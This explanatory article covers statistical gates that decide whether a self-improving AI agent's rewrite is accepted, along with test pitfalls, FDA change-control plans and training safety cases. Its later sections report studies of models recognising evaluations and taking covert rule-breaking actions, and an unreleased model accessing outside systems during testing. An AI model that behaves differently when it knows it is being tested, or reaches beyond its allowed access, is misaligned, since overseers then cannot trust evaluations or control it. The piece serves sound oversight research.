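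The stake affects which improvements the gate can detect. A version that wins 55 of every 100 comparisons and loses the rest is better than the old one. But with a stake of 0.2, the wealth after 100 comparisons is 1.2⁵⁵ × 0.8⁴⁵, or about 0.99, so the evidence never builds up. With a stake of 0.1, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 600 comparisons.

The first version of the paper reported a gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, which the gate accepted after 30 training runs of each version. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger images, one edit looked 2.9 points better in a short screening test, but no edit passed the longer confirmation test, and one was 4 points worse than the old settings.

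In a more cautious 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues give the matched gain on CIFAR-100 as 1.5 points, because the earlier figure used a different baseline. They also no longer count two other acceptances as certified, because the bounds in their graphs didn't support them.

The revision includes a small tuning problem in which the true quality of every setting is known. Over 2,000 simulated series, the gates compared as follows:

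| Gate | Series with at least one bad update | Final score | Comparisons per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| short screening test only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| longer test, with no shared budget | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The longer test clearly helped, but the shared budget had a drawback and no visible benefit. In separate 40-round simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of series with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the systems ended with lower scores because the gate also rejected useful changes.

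Wu and colleagues then ran the gate on a real training process, with two candidates and a total budget of 5%. The first candidate had a lower learning rate, the setting that determines how much each training step changes the weights. In 25,000 comparisons, it was right where the old network was wrong 3,941 times and the reverse 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but its counts were 401 and 405, so the gate kept the first one. This shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

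The shrinking shares also make long-term improvement harder. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of accepted rewrites is finite, even in an endless series. To keep improving, the system has to gather more evidence for later candidates, as in the table of trials above.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

A designer might accept a few bad updates if most are good. For this case, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. This limit addresses the problem in the earlier example, where about five in six installed candidates were bad.

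The TRUST gate also bets on comparisons, but it lowers its threshold as it accepts more updates. In the main experiment, the error limit is 30% over 30 rounds, or about 1% per round, so the first candidate has to reach a betting wealth of about 100. After four acceptances, the permitted error rises to about 5% and a wealth of 20 is enough, because one mistake among five accepted updates is a smaller share than one out of one. A language model can move some of the error budget towards promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model guesses wrong, because the gate fixes the threshold before the test.

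Gao and colleagues tested several gates on agents that edit their own harnesses. They used three benchmarks with two language models, and ran each combination five times. These are averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE, a separate test for each candidate | 22.4 | 1.1% |
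| Statistical Gödel Machine, first variant | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second variant | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The first variant of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three updates across all its runs, and the second accepted none. This is good evidence that TRUST avoids bad updates without blocking progress. The evidence that it produces better agents is weaker, because its lead over the simple rule of accepting any higher score is only 1.2 points, and that rule scored higher in two of the six combinations.

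The guarantee also permits small losses, because this experiment counts an update as unacceptable only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 points. Five updates that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total without violating the guarantee. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem, known as bio-creep, in updates to medical software. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference would prevent it.

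### Gains in one place and losses in another

Agents often rewrite themselves in response to failures, so a new version may fix those failures but break something that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for accepting such a rewrite. The gain on the failed tasks has to be larger than the greatest possible loss on the others.

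Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a new harness solves half of these, which adds 10 points to the overall success rate. On the remaining 80%, the success rate may change by an average of up to 5 points per task. The loss there is at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so the overall gain is at least 6. The gate only has estimates, though. If they could be off by 2 points for the gain, 1 for the average change and 2 for the failure rate, the guaranteed gain is smaller:

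    10 − 2 − 0.82 × (5 + 1)   =   about 3.1 points

Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up over many rewrites, and that the overall chance of error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. But the rule stops working for a very good agent. If the agent already succeeds on 97% of its tasks, it can gain at most 3 points, while the rule allows for a loss of 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points, so even a perfect successor would fail the test. For this case, Cai and colleagues propose a second rule based on evidence of the candidate's actual losses.

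### Why capacity needs a limit

A test score can also rise because the system has become better at fitting its data without learning anything general. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, their retitled paper on the utility-learning tension, illustrate this with an agent that sorts numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. A polynomial of degree 1 can only split the number line at one point, but one of degree 999 can reproduce any labels on 1,000 different numbers, including random labels. A perfect score on those numbers is therefore no evidence that the agent will label another number correctly.

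An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit can therefore exceed any limit on capacity and lose its guarantee of learning, as we saw with postconditions. The new version makes clear that the limit must apply to all the models the agent could reach, taken together, and not just to each model family separately. An agent that can pick any family can fit anything, even if each family contains one fixed rule and so has no capacity to fit data by itself.

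The gate, which tests both capacity and improvement on validation data, also limits the number of rewrites. Suppose the true error starts at 20% and cannot fall below 5%. If every accepted edit must lower it by at least 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 edits.

In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, an agent without a capacity limit ended with a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with the limit. In another, the model family stayed fixed and the agent changed only its training procedure, and a limit on the total size of the training steps kept the scores on training data and new data close together. These simulations are small, and large neural networks often generalise well even though they have enough capacity to memorise their data. Wang and colleagues accept this and claim only that the worst-case guarantee is lost.

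### How tests mislead

All these calculations depend on the test resembling what happens after installation, which can fail in several ways.

**Reusing the test set.** Suppose 30 candidates are exactly as good as the old agent, which solves half of all possible tasks. On a test of 200 tasks, we can expect the best of them to score about 57% by luck. If the agent then bases its next candidates on that result, it starts to fit those 200 tasks in particular.

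The safest solution is to draw new test data for each candidate, which is easy when the data come from a motor's sensor but expensive when people have to write the tasks. Wang and colleagues' gate can reuse validation data because its margin covers every model in a family chosen beforehand. Gao and colleagues demand better results when a task is likely to have appeared in an earlier test. In one experiment, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement without this correction, and a strong correction reduced that share to zero. However, their guarantee holds only if the correction is strong enough, and they have no method for calculating how strong it should be.

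**Changing the inputs.** A successor can affect which inputs it receives. Suppose a new routine fails only on readings above 4.9, which made up 0.05% of readings under the old routine. The new routine drives the motor harder, so 10% of readings are now above 4.9. The test result was correct for the old readings, but the failure rate in service is 200 times as high. A proof of K wouldn't have this problem, because it covers every reading from 0 to 5 however often each occurs. To account for changes in users' tasks, Cai and colleagues subtract a penalty from the guaranteed gain. The penalty depends on how far the mix of tasks has moved, which the designer still has to measure or limit.

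Tests can miss rare failures. A routine that fails once in a million readings has a 99.7% chance of passing 2,995 trials. If the control loop runs ten times a second, that routine will fail about every 28 hours. A failure rate of 0.1%, the limit in our test, would mean 864 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Passing a test on random inputs is also poor evidence that a routine is safe from an attacker, who can search for the one input that makes it fail.

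A language model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Their score can be read as the chance of picking out the test when given one of each, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, scored 83%, and people scored 92%.

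There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

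By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had started to limit what evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test, and Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

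More trials don't help here, because 2,995 passes on inputs that look like tests are evidence only about behaviour on such inputs. Many rewrites could also make the problem worse, because if two candidates would behave equally badly in service, the gate is more likely to admit the one that recognises the test. Tests built from records of real use are harder to recognise, and a monitor can check behaviour on real inputs after installation.

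### Two contracts that people run by hand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a contract of this kind for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. As a triple, the arrangement is roughly:

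    { the FDA has authorised a plan that covers this change,
      and the updated device has passed the tests in the plan }
    install the update
    { the device still has the same intended use,
      and it performs as well as the plan requires }

For example, a plan for software that finds fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a separate test set. The FDA checks the plan once, before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer then checks each update against the plan and keeps records that the FDA can inspect. If an update falls outside the plan, the manufacturer may need a new review.

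This resembles a gate that the system can't rewrite, since the manufacturer can't relax the plan's tests on its own. But the manufacturer wants the update and also runs the tests, so the contract depends on honest records and on test data that the developers haven't used for training. A plan can also suffer from bio-creep if it compares each update only with the previous one.

The second contract covers whether to continue training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. The same company trained the model, chose the safeguards and decided when they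 were good enough.

In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases be required before frontier training continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for a long time. Applied to training, the contract would be roughly:

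    { a reviewer has accepted a safety case
      for the next stage of training }
    continue training
    { the risk stayed acceptable under the conditions
      that the safety case describes }

A safety case can include proofs and test results, but no program can check the whole argument, so a person has to judge it. The choice of reviewer therefore matters more than it did for Milawa's proofs. If the developer reviews its own safety case, the rule adds little to what OpenAI did in August. An outside reviewer would need enough access to the model and the training systems to test the developer's claims.

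Training also changes the model that a safety case describes. The case might depend on a test showing that the model can't break out of its sealed environment. If the model gains that ability during training, the case is out of date, like a stored theorem about code that the gate has since replaced. The case therefore has to name the model version it covers and specify when developers must stop training and repeat the tests.
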